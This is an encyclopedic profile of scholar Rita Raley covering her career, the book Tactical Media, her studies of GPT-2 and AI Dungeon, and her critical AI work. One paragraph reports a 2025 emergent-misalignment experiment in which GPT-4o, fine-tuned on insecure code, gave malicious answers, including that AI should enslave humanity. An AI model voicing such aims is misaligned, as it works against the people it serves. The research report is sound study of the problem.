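# Rita Raley: career, Tactical Media and writing on AI

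## Career and the book Tactical Media

Rita Raley is Professor of English at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB). She writes about new media art, electronic literature (literary works made for computers and dependent on them) and, in recent years, artificial intelligence. Her field is the digital humanities, which covers both humanities research that uses computational methods and research that studies computational culture. She mostly does the second. Her AI essays deal largely with language models, programs that can generate text because they assign probabilities to what comes next. She wrote about OpenAI's language model GPT-2 with Minh Hua, about "critical AI" as a field with Jennifer Rhee, and about AI and universities with Matthew Kirschenbaum and, separately, Colin Milburn.

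Rita Raley's book *Tactical Media* (2009) is about artists who use websites, games and data displays to interfere with political and economic power, usually briefly and without expecting to overthrow it.

### Career

Raley's first subject was the English language. Romantic Circles' *Rita Raley*, an early biographical note, lists her as an assistant professor at the University of Minnesota, with articles on English studies in British India, globalization and postcolonial studies. In one article from Minnesota, *On Global English and the Transmutation of Postcolonial Studies* (1999), she criticized departments' new practice of teaching postcolonial writing under the broader label "Literature in English". The label made room for Kenyan, Jamaican and Australian writers beside British and American ones, but Raley thought it worked against its own purpose because it gave students and teachers an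 excuse not to study other languages and kept English at the center. A footnote on how English commands stand out in programming languages such as BASIC and COBOL is an early sign of her interest in code.

She had moved to Santa Barbara by 2002, when the Electronic Literature Organization's *Rita Raley* (2002) described her as an assistant professor teaching digital humanities and global literary studies. She held the same rank in 2007, according to the UC New Media Research Directory's *Raley, Rita* (2007), and had also been a visiting assistant professor at Rice University. She was then working on three books: *Tactical Media*; *Reading Code*, a study of programming code; and *Global English and the Academy*, the project that the 1999 article was part of.

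UCSB Comparative Literature lists a Fulbright appointment for Raley at the University of Bergen in Norway in spring 2011, with a research project on electronic literature, and a residency in Amsterdam that December as a guest of the Dutch Foundation for Literature. She was a visiting associate professor at New York University in 2012–13 and has also held fellowships at the National Humanities Center and UCLA. She edited the *Electronic Literature Collection, Volume 2* (2011) with Laura Borràs, Talan Memmott and Brian Kim Stefans, and she co-edits Electronic Mediations, the University of Minnesota Press series in which her own book appeared.

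In a 2017 interview, *Rita Raley*, Roy Christopher asked Raley whether any humanities were still not digital. She answered "No", then said that computers had changed research in every discipline and that some humanities scholars should keep thinking about what computers cannot capture.

Raley is also the elected chair of the Santa Barbara division of the Academic Senate, the body through which University of California faculty take part in shared governance of the institution. She chaired the division's Graduate Council in 2011–12 and its Program Review Panel in 2015–17, and was vice-chair of the division in 2020–22 and 2023–24. The UCSB Academic Senate's *Divisional Chair's Newsletter* (2024) announced her election as chair, and the UCSB English Department gives her term as 2024–2028. In July 2026 she reported in the UCSB Academic Senate's *Divisional Chairs Newsletter* (2026) that the division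 had approved three new degrees that year, including a B.S. in Artificial Intelligence, which UCSB and UC San Diego are the first UC campuses to offer. She thanked the councils that had reviewed the proposals and called their review "the substance of the Senate's authority over the curriculum". Her job involves the question of who decides what a university teaches, and with what technology, which she has since written about.

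### What tactical media means

Raley did not coin the term "tactical media", which Michael Dieter, a media scholar at the University of Amsterdam, traces to a 1997 statement by Geert Lovink and David Garcia. They wrote it for Next Five Minutes, a series of Amsterdam events for artists and activists. Camcorders and computers had become cheap enough for people outside governments and broadcasting companies to make their own media. Lovink and Garcia took the word "tactical" from the French theorist Michel de Certeau, who distinguished the strategies of institutions that control a system and set its rules from tactics, the small, opportunistic ways everyone else uses that system.

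Raley's definition of tactical media concerns signs more than devices. In its widest sense, she writes, tactical media temporarily disrupts "a dominant semiotic regime", meaning the signs and stories through which a society ordinarily understands itself (p. 6, quoted in Whiki's reading notes, *Raley 2009*). During the disruption, the usual messages are no longer fixed and "critical thinking becomes possible".

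A prank by the Yes Men, a duo who impersonate company officials, shows what Raley has in mind. In December 2004 one of them, Andy Bichlbaum, appeared on television as "Jude Finisterra", a spokesman for Dow Chemical, and apologized for the Bhopal disaster, the 1984 industrial accident in India that killed thousands. Some two hours later, Dow put out a statement disowning the interview (Yeun Au, 2011, *Book review*). The broadcast compensated nobody in Bhopal, but it showed viewers what an apology would look like and made Dow publicly deny having given one.

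The artists in Raley's book have neither a revolutionary movement's program nor the manifesto that often comes with it, and they don't propose who should hold power after a revolution. She describes their work on the first page as a "micropolitics of disruption, intervention, and education", and on page 10 as an avant-garde that "lacks a big picture, and refuses strategy". She also distinguishes it from street marches. According to the summary in WBS's *Tactical Media*, her reason is that global finance and the security state after September 11 have become decentralized and largely virtual, and artists now copy their workings to exploit them from within. A website or simulation gets closer to the network on which a bank trades than a crowd outside its headquarters does. But Raley admits on page 12 that this kind of protest becomes in a sense "the mirror image of its object".

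Raley later softened the contrast between tactical media and street protest. In 2013, after the Occupy protests against economic inequality, she told Trevor Hoag in *Interview with Rita Raley* that Occupy could not have happened without digital technology or "without bodies in the square". The student movements that impressed her most had mixed banners and leaflets with memes and flash mobs.

The book's introduction has the subtitle "Tactical Media as Virtuosic Performance". Raley's artists resemble a virtuoso pianist, whose skill is in the playing, needs listeners and leaves no object behind. For them, "the doing, the performance, is all", and a product that someone could buy is secondary. The word "performance" also draws attention to the audience, who remember the event afterward. Raley told Hoag that photographs and interviews preserve some of the work, but that such an archive is always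 incomplete and the work survives mostly because people tell each other about it.

"Virtuosic" refers to skill, and here Raley departs from de Certeau, whose users make do with what producers give them. Many tactical media artists write their own software and build their own devices, so for Raley tactics become "tools for users who are also producers". Calling the work performance also affects how one judges it, since a performance such as a concert hasn't failed because it ended. But some of these artists took on subjects about as large as immigration law, which nobody expects a concert to change.

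### A road sign, a war game and a planetarium

The first chapter, "Border Hacks", begins with a group named DoEAT altering highway signs near the US–Mexican border, which required no computer. The signs show the silhouette of a father, mother and child to warn drivers that migrants may be running across the road. DoEAT pasted the words "Free Market" and "Now Hiring" beneath the figures. The official sign presents the family as a traffic hazard, while the new captions explain that they are on the road because employers on the other side want workers. Raley claims that a hack like this makes an everyday sign strange again, so that a driver who has passed it many times reads it.

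The same chapter covers electronic civil disobedience, which adapts the sit-in to the internet. In a denial-of-service attack, people or their computers send a website so many requests that ordinary visitors cannot get in. Raley places such attacks at the direct-action end of her range and data visualization at the symbolic end. Speaking to Hoag, she objected to the habit of treating these attacks as terrorism when one could as easily describe them as civil disobedience. She did not think the technique good in itself, and said that white supremacists might well use it too. The comparison with a sit-in is weak in one respect, because sit-in participants show their faces and usually expect arrest, while Raley stresses how much anonymity matters to online activists.

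"Virtual War", the second chapter, discusses what Raley calls persuasive gaming. In *September 12: A Toy World*, the player looks down on an unnamed Middle Eastern city where terrorists move about, and can bomb it. The more the player bombs, the more terrorists appear, and there is no way to win. Better aim, which most games reward, does not help because the bombing itself produces more terrorists. Anyone who plays for a few minutes discovers the game's argument about the "war on terror" through this rule, without a written message.

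Au reports Raley's wider point that the parameters a developer sets can determine what players experience, and that players seldom see them. She applies this to games across the political spectrum, including recruiting games by Christian and Muslim extremists and by the US government. The point seems right, and it also applies to *September 12*. Its designers chose the rule that bombing breeds terrorists, and a designer with other politics could write a game in which bombing works. *September 12* can therefore present a view about war vividly, but it is not evidence for that view. A close reading of its rules also does not show whether playing it changed players' minds.

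The third chapter, "Speculative Capital", centers on *Black Shoals: Stock Market Planetarium*, an installation by Lise Autogena and Joshua Portway. The installation's title is a pun on the Black–Scholes formula, a standard method for pricing stock options. Visitors looked up at a dome showing a night sky. Each star stood for a company on the stock market and glowed when traders bought and sold its shares, based on a feed of real market data. Simple digital creatures lived among the stars, fed on their light, and tried to survive and breed.

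Raley spends much of the chapter on what separates art made with live market data from the screens of prices on a bank's trading floor. She says the difference is the model that stands between the data and the viewer. Other works in the chapter draw currencies as flocks of migrating birds, or a market as a plant that gets light and water according to how its stocks perform. These interpretations compete with the neoclassical picture of a market that tends toward equilibrium by itself. The creatures in *Black Shoals*, like many people, depend for their lives on trading that they did not start and cannot influence.

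Comparing the market to a starry sky could flatter it, because a starry sky is beautiful and nobody can be blamed for it or change it. Raley shows some awareness of this danger by setting data works beside Allan Sekula's photographs of harbors and shipping containers, which show the heavy goods and physical distances that a price feed leaves out. She uses the word "parallax", the shift in how a thing looks from a second position, for what a viewer gains from seeing the two together. On this account, *Black Shoals* is most effective as criticism when seen alongside other works, since a visitor who saw only the dome might have come away thinking that the stock market was beautiful.

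### What a temporary disturbance can do

The usual complaint about tactical media is that it changes very little, since a road crew can peel off the stickers and a player can close the game. Dieter records the criticism that such projects do not last and that the system easily reabsorbs them afterward. Raley's own remark about the mirror image makes the point about reabsorption harder to dismiss, because a bank could happily install *Black Shoals* in its lobby if the work looks enough like a financial display.

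The entry in WBS finds a different problem, an inconsistency in the artists' outlook. They believe symbols can alter reality but doubt that people can bring about a revolution. It is odd to expect a picture of the market to change how people act while ruling out in advance that they might act together on a large scale.

Governments sometimes saw the work as potentially harmful. Dieter mentions the US arrest of Steve Kurtz, a member of the Critical Art Ensemble, the collective that people most often associate with the term "tactical media". The case against Kurtz failed. His arrest shows that officials were alarmed, which is some evidence that the art reached them, but it does not show that the art achieved what its makers wanted.

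On page 27, Raley writes that a skeptic might ask what difference a temporary disturbance makes. She replies that spontaneous eruptions and brief escapes from control "surely play their part in making possible the opening for political transformations". Her reply relies heavily on the word "surely". She claims only that such moments help to keep change possible, not that any particular hack led to a particular change, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against her claim.

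When Hoag asked Raley in an interview which digital practices had worked best, she said that one could only answer case by case, after asking what the participants wanted. Some want a concrete result, some want attention, and others want to discover that they are able to act at all. Four years later, she told Christopher that she was "agnostic" about what counts as tactical media and was happy with anything that "gets the job done, whatever the job". In her view, people have to decide for themselves what makes an action meaningful, and acting is the only guard against the apathy that follows defeat. This is reasonable advice for activists, but as a standard for critics it is too easy to meet, because a group that wanted only to feel its own power can nearly always report success.

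Raley's best reply may be an example she gave Hoag in passing. For *Swipe*, a collective named Preemptive Media set up a bar in art galleries. Visitors bought a drink and got a receipt listing all the information the bar had collected about them during the sale. The group also made a calculator that put a price on each item, such as a home address or social security number, and gave visitors ways to contact their representatives in Congress about privacy. The aim of this piece is specific enough to check, because someone could have asked visitors as they left whether they had learned at the bar how much the barcode on a driver's license reveals.

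By 2013 Raley no longer saw disruption as all there was to tactical media, and she doubted that it ever had been. She told Hoag that it was now "just one tactic that one can use", alongside slower work such as repairing housing and building alternative networks. She was conceding part of the complaint about short-lived projects, but not the part about absorption, because a company can take over an alternative network as easily as a protest.

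The book has lasted better among scholars than most of the works it discusses. Jodie Nicotra (2011), in *The Irritants of Empire*, reviewed it as a contribution to the debate over which kinds of activism still work under neoliberal globalization. *Tactical Engagement through Gaming and Narrowcasting*, a later chapter on digital media, uses Raley's preference for micropolitics over grand revolutions to choose which projects to study. Au recommended the book to artists and critics but warned that some knowledge of economics and the history of computing would help.

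## From machine translation to the study of GPT-2

Raley came to language models through two earlier interests, programming code and machine translation. In the early 2000s she wrote about hypertext and "codework", online writing in which poets mix fragments of programming languages with ordinary words. Her website lists the essays "Reveal Codes" and "Code.surface || Code.depth". *Machine Translation and Global English* (2003) connected translation software with her first subject, the spread of English. She and Christine Mitchell later edited a journal issue on machine translation, *Translation-Machination* (2018). In it they warned against treating the machine as the limit of translation, because people who do so still use what the machines produce. By then Raley was discussing translation software and text generators together, as in her 2017 keynote to the Electronic Literature Organization,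 *Machine Writing: Translation, Generation, Automation* (2018).

### Translation as pattern recognition

Rule-based translation software uses grammar to rebuild the meaning of a sentence in another language. Statistical software, which Google Translate relied on in the early 2010s, uses a huge stock of human-written documents to calculate which phrase in one language is most likely to match a phrase in another. In *Algorithmic Translations*, Raley (2016) saw this as a divide between "what is meant" and "sheer pattern recognition", and thought it mattered more than the old quarrel over whether literature can be translated.

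Her main example is *Lingua Franca*, by the artist Baden Pailthorpe, who ran each paragraph of George Orwell's *1984* through the 58 languages that Google Translate then offered, returning to English after each language. Only five words of the first paragraph survived, and its opening line, about a bright cold day in April and clocks striking thirteen, came out as "April that he recognized three times".

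Raley considered it too neat to say that people translate with understanding and machines without it. She also discussed a 1997 project by Antoni Muntadas, in which human translators passed a single sentence about communications systems through 22 languages. One of them eventually received a sentence about "systems of analysis". Human translators had blundered too, and Google's software worked only because it drew on what people had written. Meanwhile, autocorrect was altering what people typed. Raley concluded that nobody could be certain any longer which text a person had produced and which an algorithm had altered, and that the claim of a "categorical, metaphysical difference" between the two was untenable.

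The first half of this conclusion has held up very well. The second half does not follow from it, because a forged signature is still a forgery even if nobody can detect it. Raley's essay also depends on some difference of this kind, since its subject is the divide between meaning and pattern recognition.

### Ovid's unicorn

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), saying it was worried about misuse such as disinformation. It first released a version with 117 million parameters. In August, after two graduate students had made their own copy of the full model, it released a version with 774 million, and in November it released the full model. Until then, most people could judge the full model only by samples OpenAI had picked. The most famous was a news report about a herd of English-speaking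 unicorns in the Andes, called "Ovid's Unicorn" in the text.

In the week of the full release, Raley gave a conference talk, *In the Wake of Ovid's Unicorn* (2019). She had given GPT-2 the same opening, and on the second try it produced a text in which a scientist compares the unicorns to "a giant-sized sheep". She concluded that GPT-2 works, though she called this judgment subjective. She said this was partly because the best samples come from choosing each next word with some randomness instead of always taking the most likely one. OpenAI's sample has a "natural fountain" in the valley where a reader would expect a waterfall, and Raley thought such small surprises made the prose seem human.

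She was also interested in OpenAI's training data for the model, some 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Earlier training collections such as Wikipedia had an implicit standard of correct English, but this one had no common standard and no source that a reader could recognize in the output. Raley then asked at what point a larger model, a GPT-3, would behave in a qualitatively different way, a question she had not seen anyone raise.

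The talk ended with ten proposals for teaching. Students should learn what a Python function is and how to detect disinformation, and should be required to study a second language for the "direct experience of being not-at-home in language". Twenty years earlier, she had complained that English departments were giving students an excuse to avoid this.

### AI Dungeon and citizen NLP

Raley wrote her two main studies of GPT-2 with Minh Hua. The first, *Playing with Unicorns* (2020), is about *AI Dungeon 2*, a text adventure in which the player can type any action and GPT-2 continues the story. The article refers to UCSB as "our campus"; by the time of the second study, Hua was at Johns Hopkins University.

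Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University, had built the first version at a hackathon. For the second he fine-tuned the full GPT-2, training it further on a smaller set of texts made up of choose-your-own-adventure stories. It came out on December 5, 2019. Within three days the data charges had reached $50,000, and the university lab paying them had to shut the game down. Players set up their own way of sharing the files within 12 hours. The game had 100,000 players within a week of its release and about a million by mid-February 2020, after Walton's company had moved it to a website and phone apps.

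Hua and Raley asked how anyone could evaluate a work like *AI Dungeon*. One candidate was Critical Code Studies, which interprets source code as a cultural text. Its model study, *10 PRINT*, is a book about one line of BASIC that draws an endless maze. A reader of that line can work out what the computer will do next. GPT-2's code sets out the computer's operations, but the model's behavior also depends on parameters learned in training, which nobody can read like a program. They therefore doubted that studying the code of *AI Dungeon* alone would reveal much.

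Benchmark scores did not satisfy them either. GLUE, then the standard test of language ability, combined nine sets of tasks, such as deciding what a pronoun refers to. GPT-2 was not on its leaderboard, and GLUE did not measure writing, which was GPT-2's main strength. Automatic scores for generated text compare the output with a reference text. That makes sense for a model trained on Barack Obama's speeches, since the output should sound like Obama, but a model trained on 8 million assorted pages has no equivalent point of comparison.

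Hua and Raley also ran experiments of their own. Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel" imagines a library of every possible book, nearly all of them gibberish, and a website now generates its pages. They fine-tuned a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 on an excerpt from the site. After an hour, the model produced nonsense even when they gave it sensible text to continue. From this they learned about overfitting, a model's tendency to match a limited set of training data too closely, and saw that an hour of training on bad data could undo what GPT-2 had learned from 40 gigabytes of English. They also tried and failed to generate a new "Jabberwocky" with GPT-2, which they attributed to having too little nonsense verse to train on.

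Most players of *AI Dungeon* would never fine-tune a model, but they could experiment with GPT-2 through the game's commands. "Revert" let them return to an earlier point in the story and continue differently. "Remember" stored a fact, which the program then added to the text GPT-2 received before every prediction. Hua and Raley needed it when they wanted to play a unicorn, because the game kept treating them as human. "Alter" let players rewrite GPT-2's latest output.

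The authors' best example of "alter" comes from a story about an American inventor and some unicorns. They had not given the inventor a gender, but GPT-2 produced the words "The inventor succeeds, but unfortunately his invention". They changed the pronoun from male to female. Without further help, GPT-2 then wrote a line in which the inventor announces that "she has bred the first unicorn calves". A language model bases its predictions on the preceding text, so a female pronoun makes another one more likely.

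The correction did not change the model's parameters, however, so the next player to introduce an inventor could again expect a man. Hua and Raley admit that such corrections cannot remove the model's biases, but also write that a player can "implicitly train" the system. "Train" is the wrong word for a correction that lasts for only one story, unless the developers later use the corrected stories as training data.

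They call this involvement of ordinary users in testing and shaping language models "citizen NLP" (natural language processing). They borrow from Colin Milburn, later Raley's co-author, the idea that play lets amateurs learn about a science they have no hope of mastering. They think play also improved evaluation, because players constantly decided what counted as good output and could act on their decisions. They concede that the arrangement resembles social media, where people exchange their labor and data for a free service.

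The paper mentions only as a curiosity that players competed to post the weirdest stories they could get, and that such posts dominated the game's forums. This is a further problem, because the funniest results from a million players are a good guide to what GPT-2 could do, but not to how often it did it. Measuring that still requires something like a benchmark, with a fixed set of prompts and a count.

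### Reading GPT-2's code after all

The editors of a journal issue on Critical Code Studies challenged Hua and Raley to try the method they had doubted. Hua and Raley responded with *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (2023), which divides GPT-2's code into two classes. Core deep learning code defines the model and does the mathematics of prediction. Ancillary deep learning code connects the model to users, and an ordinary developer can replace it.

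OpenAI's folder of source code for GPT-2 holds five Python files. The core file, `model.py`, is full of matrix operations. A reader can see what kind of operation each line performs, but the calculations are too large for anyone to follow, and the authors say it is better to study the mathematics than the code. Two short scripts are clearly ancillary, since GPT-2 can still make predictions without them. `interactive_conditional_samples.py` takes text from the user, turns it into numbers, passes them to the model, and prints the output as words. `generate_unconditional_samples.py` does the same without any text from the user. The other two files are harder to classify, and the authors leave them between core and ancillary. One chooses the next token (a unit of text, often only part of a word), and the other converts text to numbers and back.

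Their closest reading is of a setting in the second script, `nsamples`, the number of samples that the user wants. The script keeps going as long as this condition is true:

`nsamples == 0 or generated < nsamples`

Here `generated` is the number of samples so far. Suppose the user asks for three, one at a time. The second half of the condition is true when the count is 0, 1 or 2 and false when it reaches 3, so the program stops. If `nsamples` is 0, the second half is false from the start, but the first half is always true, and an "or" requires only one of them. The program then prints samples until someone interrupts it or the computer runs out of memory or power. Zero is also the default, so this is what happens to a user who doesn't choose a number. (In one sentence Hua and Raley list a zero setting among the conditions for stopping, which is backwards, but they describe the result correctly.)

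They find it ironic that zero produces infinity, and they use the line to ask where human action affects a machine and where it doesn't. They write that people should not deal with machine learning systems by starting them and letting them run. This reads a lot into one line. Elsewhere in the same script, a zero for another setting, `top_k`, means "no restrictions", so zero here looks like a programmer's usual way to switch a limit off. Still, the example illustrates their distinction well, because the endless output comes from a loop that a beginner could rewrite to stop it, without changing `model.py`.

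*AI Dungeon* shows how much a developer can do with ancillary code. Walton replaced OpenAI's two scripts with one of his own, `play.py`, which calls other code to put GPT-2's output into the second person, cut off trailing sentences, and string past events together as the story's memory. "Revert", which feels to a player like traveling back in time, mostly subtracts from an index.

Their other case is *This Word Does Not Exist*, a website that produces invented words with definitions. The developer fine-tuned GPT-2 on entries from Urban Dictionary, with special markers between the word, its part of speech, its definition and an example of its use. GPT-2 learned to reproduce the markers, and supporting code uses them to split the output into these four parts and lay it out like a dictionary entry.

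This program also contains a blacklist of 5,763,399 words and phrases. Hua and Raley describe it as a screen for hate speech and wonder why anyone would ban "more complex" or "and guards". But the list may instead be there to reject language that already exists, since the website promises words that don't. In a footnote, they quote a formula by which the program scores its output for "creative words", and the score falls when more of the output is on the list. "More complex" would be on such a list simply because somebody had already written it. If that is right, Hua and Raley relied too much on what the phrases suggest, when the way the program uses the list was a better clue to its purpose.

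### Interfaces, weights and sentience

Hua and Raley conclude from the code that GPT-2's behavior, as users experience it, is "configured by its myriad interfaces rather than its internal predictive logic engine". The model itself only generates text, and it needs supporting code to act as a dungeon master or a lexicographer.

This is about half right for GPT-2. The interface did provide the memory, editing and censorship in *AI Dungeon*, but Walton had also fine-tuned the model on adventure stories, and the dictionary site depends on a model that has learned to write dictionary entries. The authors' own earlier experiment is the best evidence against the "rather than". Fine-tuning GPT-2 on the Library of Babel changed its weights (parameters) but not its basic task. The model had written English before and now wrote gibberish, and no interface could have made it run an adventure game well.

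The claim fits current chat models less well. Hua and Raley note that ChatGPT's process of input and output has the same structure as GPT-2's, which is true in that both take in text and predict what follows. But GPT-2 often responded to a question with more questions, as if continuing a quiz. Developers now train models on sample conversations and on ratings of their answers, so the tendency to answer questions, and to refuse some requests, is in the weights before anyone builds an interface.

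In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time, some of them recommending that AI enslave humanity. The original model gave no malicious answers to the same questions. The difference had to come from the weights. Interfaces still matter a great deal, since they determine what instructions a model receives and whether it can send email or run programs. But a critic who read only the ancillary code of a current system would miss much of what users experience.

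The other conclusion is that reading the code can "empirically rebut the fantasy of model sentience". The example is again the dictionary site, where the code shows GPT-2 to be "a mere function returning four pieces of structured lexicographic data", though a visitor might sense a mind behind a witty definition.

This is a good answer to someone who infers a mind from the witty definition, because it explains the tidy entry without one. But it doesn't show that there is no mind, since the four pieces describe only the form in which the program receives its text. The program could have cut entries typed by a person into the same four pieces, and that person would still be sentient. The question depends on the model's calculations, which the authors say nobody can follow by reading. GPT-2 very probably was not sentient, but the case for that has to rest on something else, such as a theory of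 what sentience requires. The same goes for its successors, and their better conversation doesn't settle the matter either.

The UCSB English Department lists "Optimization Is Not All You Need" as the most recent essay in Raley's series on GPT-2, an older language model.

### Borges and AI

Raley's essays with Hua are mostly cheerful about writing with machines. *Borges and AI* (2024) is much less so. Raley wrote it with Russell Samolsky, a UCSB colleague with whom she had already written about AI and alien communication. An earlier paper with the same title (2023) is a different work, which uses Borges's stories to explain language models. Raley and Samolsky's title alludes to "Borges and I", a one-page parable in which a man named Borges complains that the famous author Borges is taking over his life. Everything he loves ends up in the author's books, and when he tries to escape by inventing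 something new, that becomes the author's too.

Raley and Samolsky write that their own published work is now training data, and they expect models to predict what they were going to write next. Stylistic analysis and the comparison of texts, skills they have spent much of their careers on, "can and will be done mechanically, at speed and scale". They describe swinging between surrender and the defensive belief that a machine's output is mere artifice, and they have not settled on either.

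As evidence, they report that ChatGPT produced some of their essay's themes when they gave it the title and abstract. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an abstract states an essay's themes. A fairer test would have given ChatGPT only the title and Borges's parable. But their prediction about literary analysis did not depend on the test, and it looks more likely to be right now than it did in 2024.

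Borges first ended the parable by saying he did not know which of the two "has written" the page, then changed the verb to the present tense. Raley and Samolsky like the revision because for them, too, the takeover is still going on. They hope to "invent new forms" that AI cannot so easily absorb, but they don't describe any. In 2016 Raley had rejected a categorical difference between human and algorithmic text. Eight years later she and Samolsky wanted to assert that "at least a vestige of the unassimilable human author" survives.

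## Critical AI as a field in the humanities

Raley's studies with Hua are about a single language model. In the same years, she was helping to define a larger field, "critical AI", in which humanities scholars combine technical explanations of AI with cultural and political criticism of it. She worked with Jennifer Rhee, an English professor at Virginia Commonwealth University and the author of *The Robotic Imaginary* (2018), a book on robots and dehumanized labor. In *Critical AI*, their introduction to the June 2023 special issue of the journal *American Literature*, Raley and Rhee (2023) described "a field in formation".

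The issue grew out of a January 2021 roundtable at the Modern Language Association, the main American society of literature scholars, though Raley and Rhee developed it separately from the roundtable. They considered only AI developments before August 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, so they were describing a field that few people outside universities yet had reason to care about.

### A misleading name

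Raley and Rhee think "artificial intelligence" is a misleading name. They agree with the anthropologist Lucy Suchman that it "falsely implies something singular and unprecedented". Most current AI is based on machine learning, which means adjusting a program on data until it finds useful patterns. Raley and Rhee mention a meme in which the same statistics are met with silence when called "machine learning" but draw a huge audience when called "AI".

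They keep the word anyway, out of what they call "linguistic pragmatism", and use it much as people use "Wall Street" for American finance. Raley gave practical reasons for this in a joint interview that November with Fabian Offert, who studies AI and the digital humanities at UCSB. In *Critical Machine Learning Studies*, Offert and Raley said that a general word lets more people join the conversation and still refers to the same subject after the models change.

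They define AI as a mixture of "technological arrangements and sociotechnical practices", and also as a concept, an ideology and a *dispositif*. The technological arrangements include models, training data and chips. Sociotechnical practices are what people do with them, such as labeling photographs for pay or rejecting job applicants on a program's advice. As a concept, AI is the idea of a thinking machine, which novelists explored long before ChatGPT. As an ideology, it is a set of beliefs that serves somebody's interests, such as the belief that nobody can stop AI. *Dispositif* is the philosopher Michel Foucault's word for the arrangement of institutions, rules and devices through which power works.

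Critical AI covers so much that it could turn into criticism of technology in general. Raley and Rhee reply that the field has its own focus on data, algorithms, model design and prediction. Suchman has since objected that critics too readily accept AI as one "thing". Schjøtt, Thylstrup and Ravn took up this objection when they organized a panel on critical AI studies at a European conference in September 2026. Pragmatism is a fair answer to Suchman only if critics also name the particular system they mean.

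### What a critic should know

Raley and Rhee ask critics of AI to have three kinds of literacy. Technical literacy means knowing how programmers write, run and share code. Sociocultural literacy means understanding who profits from AI and who manages it. Historical literacy covers the history of neural networks and related fields, including probability, computer graphics and gaming. Gaming is relevant because the graphics chips that now train language models were first sold to video game players.

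In a footnote they suggest that machine behavior changed "on or about 2016", a joking reference to Virginia Woolf's remark that human character changed "on or about December 1910". In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and Google began to use a neural network in place of the statistical translation software that Raley had just written about.

They also want critics to work with the systems they study, in a laboratory, an archive or a classroom. They write that being critical means being "situated in proximity to the thing itself". One example is Hua and Raley's experiments with GPT-2. Another is Alison Adam's feminist critique of AI, which drew on her job in the 1980s developing software for a project on British Social Security law.

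In *AI Mania*, Parks quotes this advice and asks why code attracts humanities scholars more than microchips do. One likely reason is that anyone can download code, while few people can get into a chip factory. Even code is harder to get than it was. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2's code and weights, but the leading companies do not release those of their strongest models.

### Tulips and family stories

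Raley and Rhee's main example is Ridler's *Myriad (Tulips)*, an artwork about training data. Ridler says she took ten thousand photographs of tulips over three months in the Netherlands in 2018, stopping when the season ended. She handwrote a label for each photograph, noting details such as the flower's color and whether it had stripes, and fixed the photographs to a black wall with magnets. They cover more than 50 square meters.

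Ridler then used the photographs to train a generative adversarial network (GAN) for another work, *Mosaic Virus*. A GAN has two neural networks. Here, one generates images of tulips that never existed, and the other learns to distinguish them from the real photographs. The first improves by learning to produce images that the second classifies as real. A GAN can improve quickly in training and then suddenly get much worse, a pattern that Ridler, in *Mosaic Virus 2018*, links to the Dutch tulip bubble and to AI's own booms and busts.

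Ridler exhibits the data set as a work in its own right, which displays labor that usually goes unseen. Anonymous workers labeled the some fourteen million pictures, including about 1,000 of tulips, in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image recognition. Ridler had to decide for herself whether a flower was white or pale pink, and knew that someone else might have decided differently. Raley and Rhee write that a personal data set like this offers a "parallax view" of image recognition. Raley had already used the word "parallax" in *Tactical Media* for seeing the stock market from a second position.

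Ridler's tulips show convincingly that a label records somebody's decision, but they are a worse guide to language models. GPT-2 learned from web pages without labels, because the next word in the text was already the right answer. Human judgment came in earlier, when Reddit users upvoted the links that OpenAI followed to collect those pages. The nearest equivalent to Ridler's wall would be a wall of Reddit links, each shown with its upvote count.

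Stephanie Dinkins's *Not the Only One* is a talking sculpture that she calls the "multigenerational memoir of one black American family". It is based on interviews with Dinkins, her aunt and her niece. Raley and Rhee find it more affirmative than other work on language models, because Dinkins built an alternative. They use it to explain data sovereignty, the principle that people should understand and control how others collect and use data about them.

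Raley and Rhee mention only the oral histories, but these were not enough to train the model. In a 2026 Scientific American interview, *She asked a robot about race. The answer scared her*, Dinkins explained that she also needed a base of ordinary language. She had trouble finding one that did not feel "violent". In data based on films, for example, Black people would mostly be servants or supportive friends. She made her own data set of 40,000 lines, which is tiny for a language model, and the sculpture sometimes answers with non sequiturs. Dinkins prefers this to putting her family's history on top of "historic cruelty".

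A family can control a model's data, at least if it accepts a model whose output often makes no sense. Dinkins now wants to collect people's stories into a data set for fine-tuning other systems. Those systems should converse better, but the people who tell the stories would have no say over the rest of the training data.

### Interpreting models and interpreting texts

At the end of their introduction, Raley and Rhee list five lines of inquiry for the field:

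- the history of AI
- the human, including how recommendation systems shape people and whom the category excludes
- epistemology, or how AI systems classify the world and produce knowledge
- rhetoric and aesthetics, including art made with machine learning
- interpretability and explainability

In machine learning, interpretability research studies why a model produced a particular output. Raley and Rhee mention a documentary in which AlphaGo's developers cannot explain one of its moves against Lee Sedol. They also mention an acclaimed schoolteacher who was fired because of a program's inexplicable decision. They ask literary scholars to connect interpretability research with hermeneutics, the theory of how people interpret texts.

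The two kinds of interpretation are less alike than their shared name suggests. If a researcher thinks that one part of a network caused AlphaGo's move, the researcher can alter that part and see whether the program still makes the move. Nobody can test a reading of *Hamlet* this way, and two good readings can both be valid. The teacher needs something different from both, because even a perfect account of a program's calculation would not help much if the program measured the wrong thing.

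Literary training could still help in naming what researchers find inside a model. Offert and Raley point out that the same "neuron" in an image model often has several unrelated functions. They also mention a program that seemed to recognize cows but failed on a photograph of a cow on a beach, because it had learned to detect an object in front of a green pasture. Someone used to ambiguous words might be quicker to doubt that "cow" was the right name for what the program had learned, and an engineer could then test whether it was.

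Raley and Rhee also call the impenetrable black box a mythology. This is compatible with Hua and Raley's view that nobody can follow GPT-2's calculations by reading them, because researchers can study a model in other ways, such as altering it.

### The Santa Barbara center

Offert and Raley had already started a faculty group called Critical Machine Learning Studies, with funding from the University of California Humanities Research Institute (UCHRI). UCHRI's *Critical Machine Learning Studies* lists participants from four other UC campuses, in fields from informatics to film. Members read technical papers together, including the one that introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs).

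In the interview, five months after the special issue, Raley was already criticizing the field. She and Offert said that critical AI had come to interpret AI mainly "as a media discourse" and neglected the actual models. They wanted scholars to study "snapshots", meaning a specific model at a specific time. In class, for example, their students read a 2018 paper on inferring people's sexual orientation from their faces and list what it assumes about sexuality and AI.

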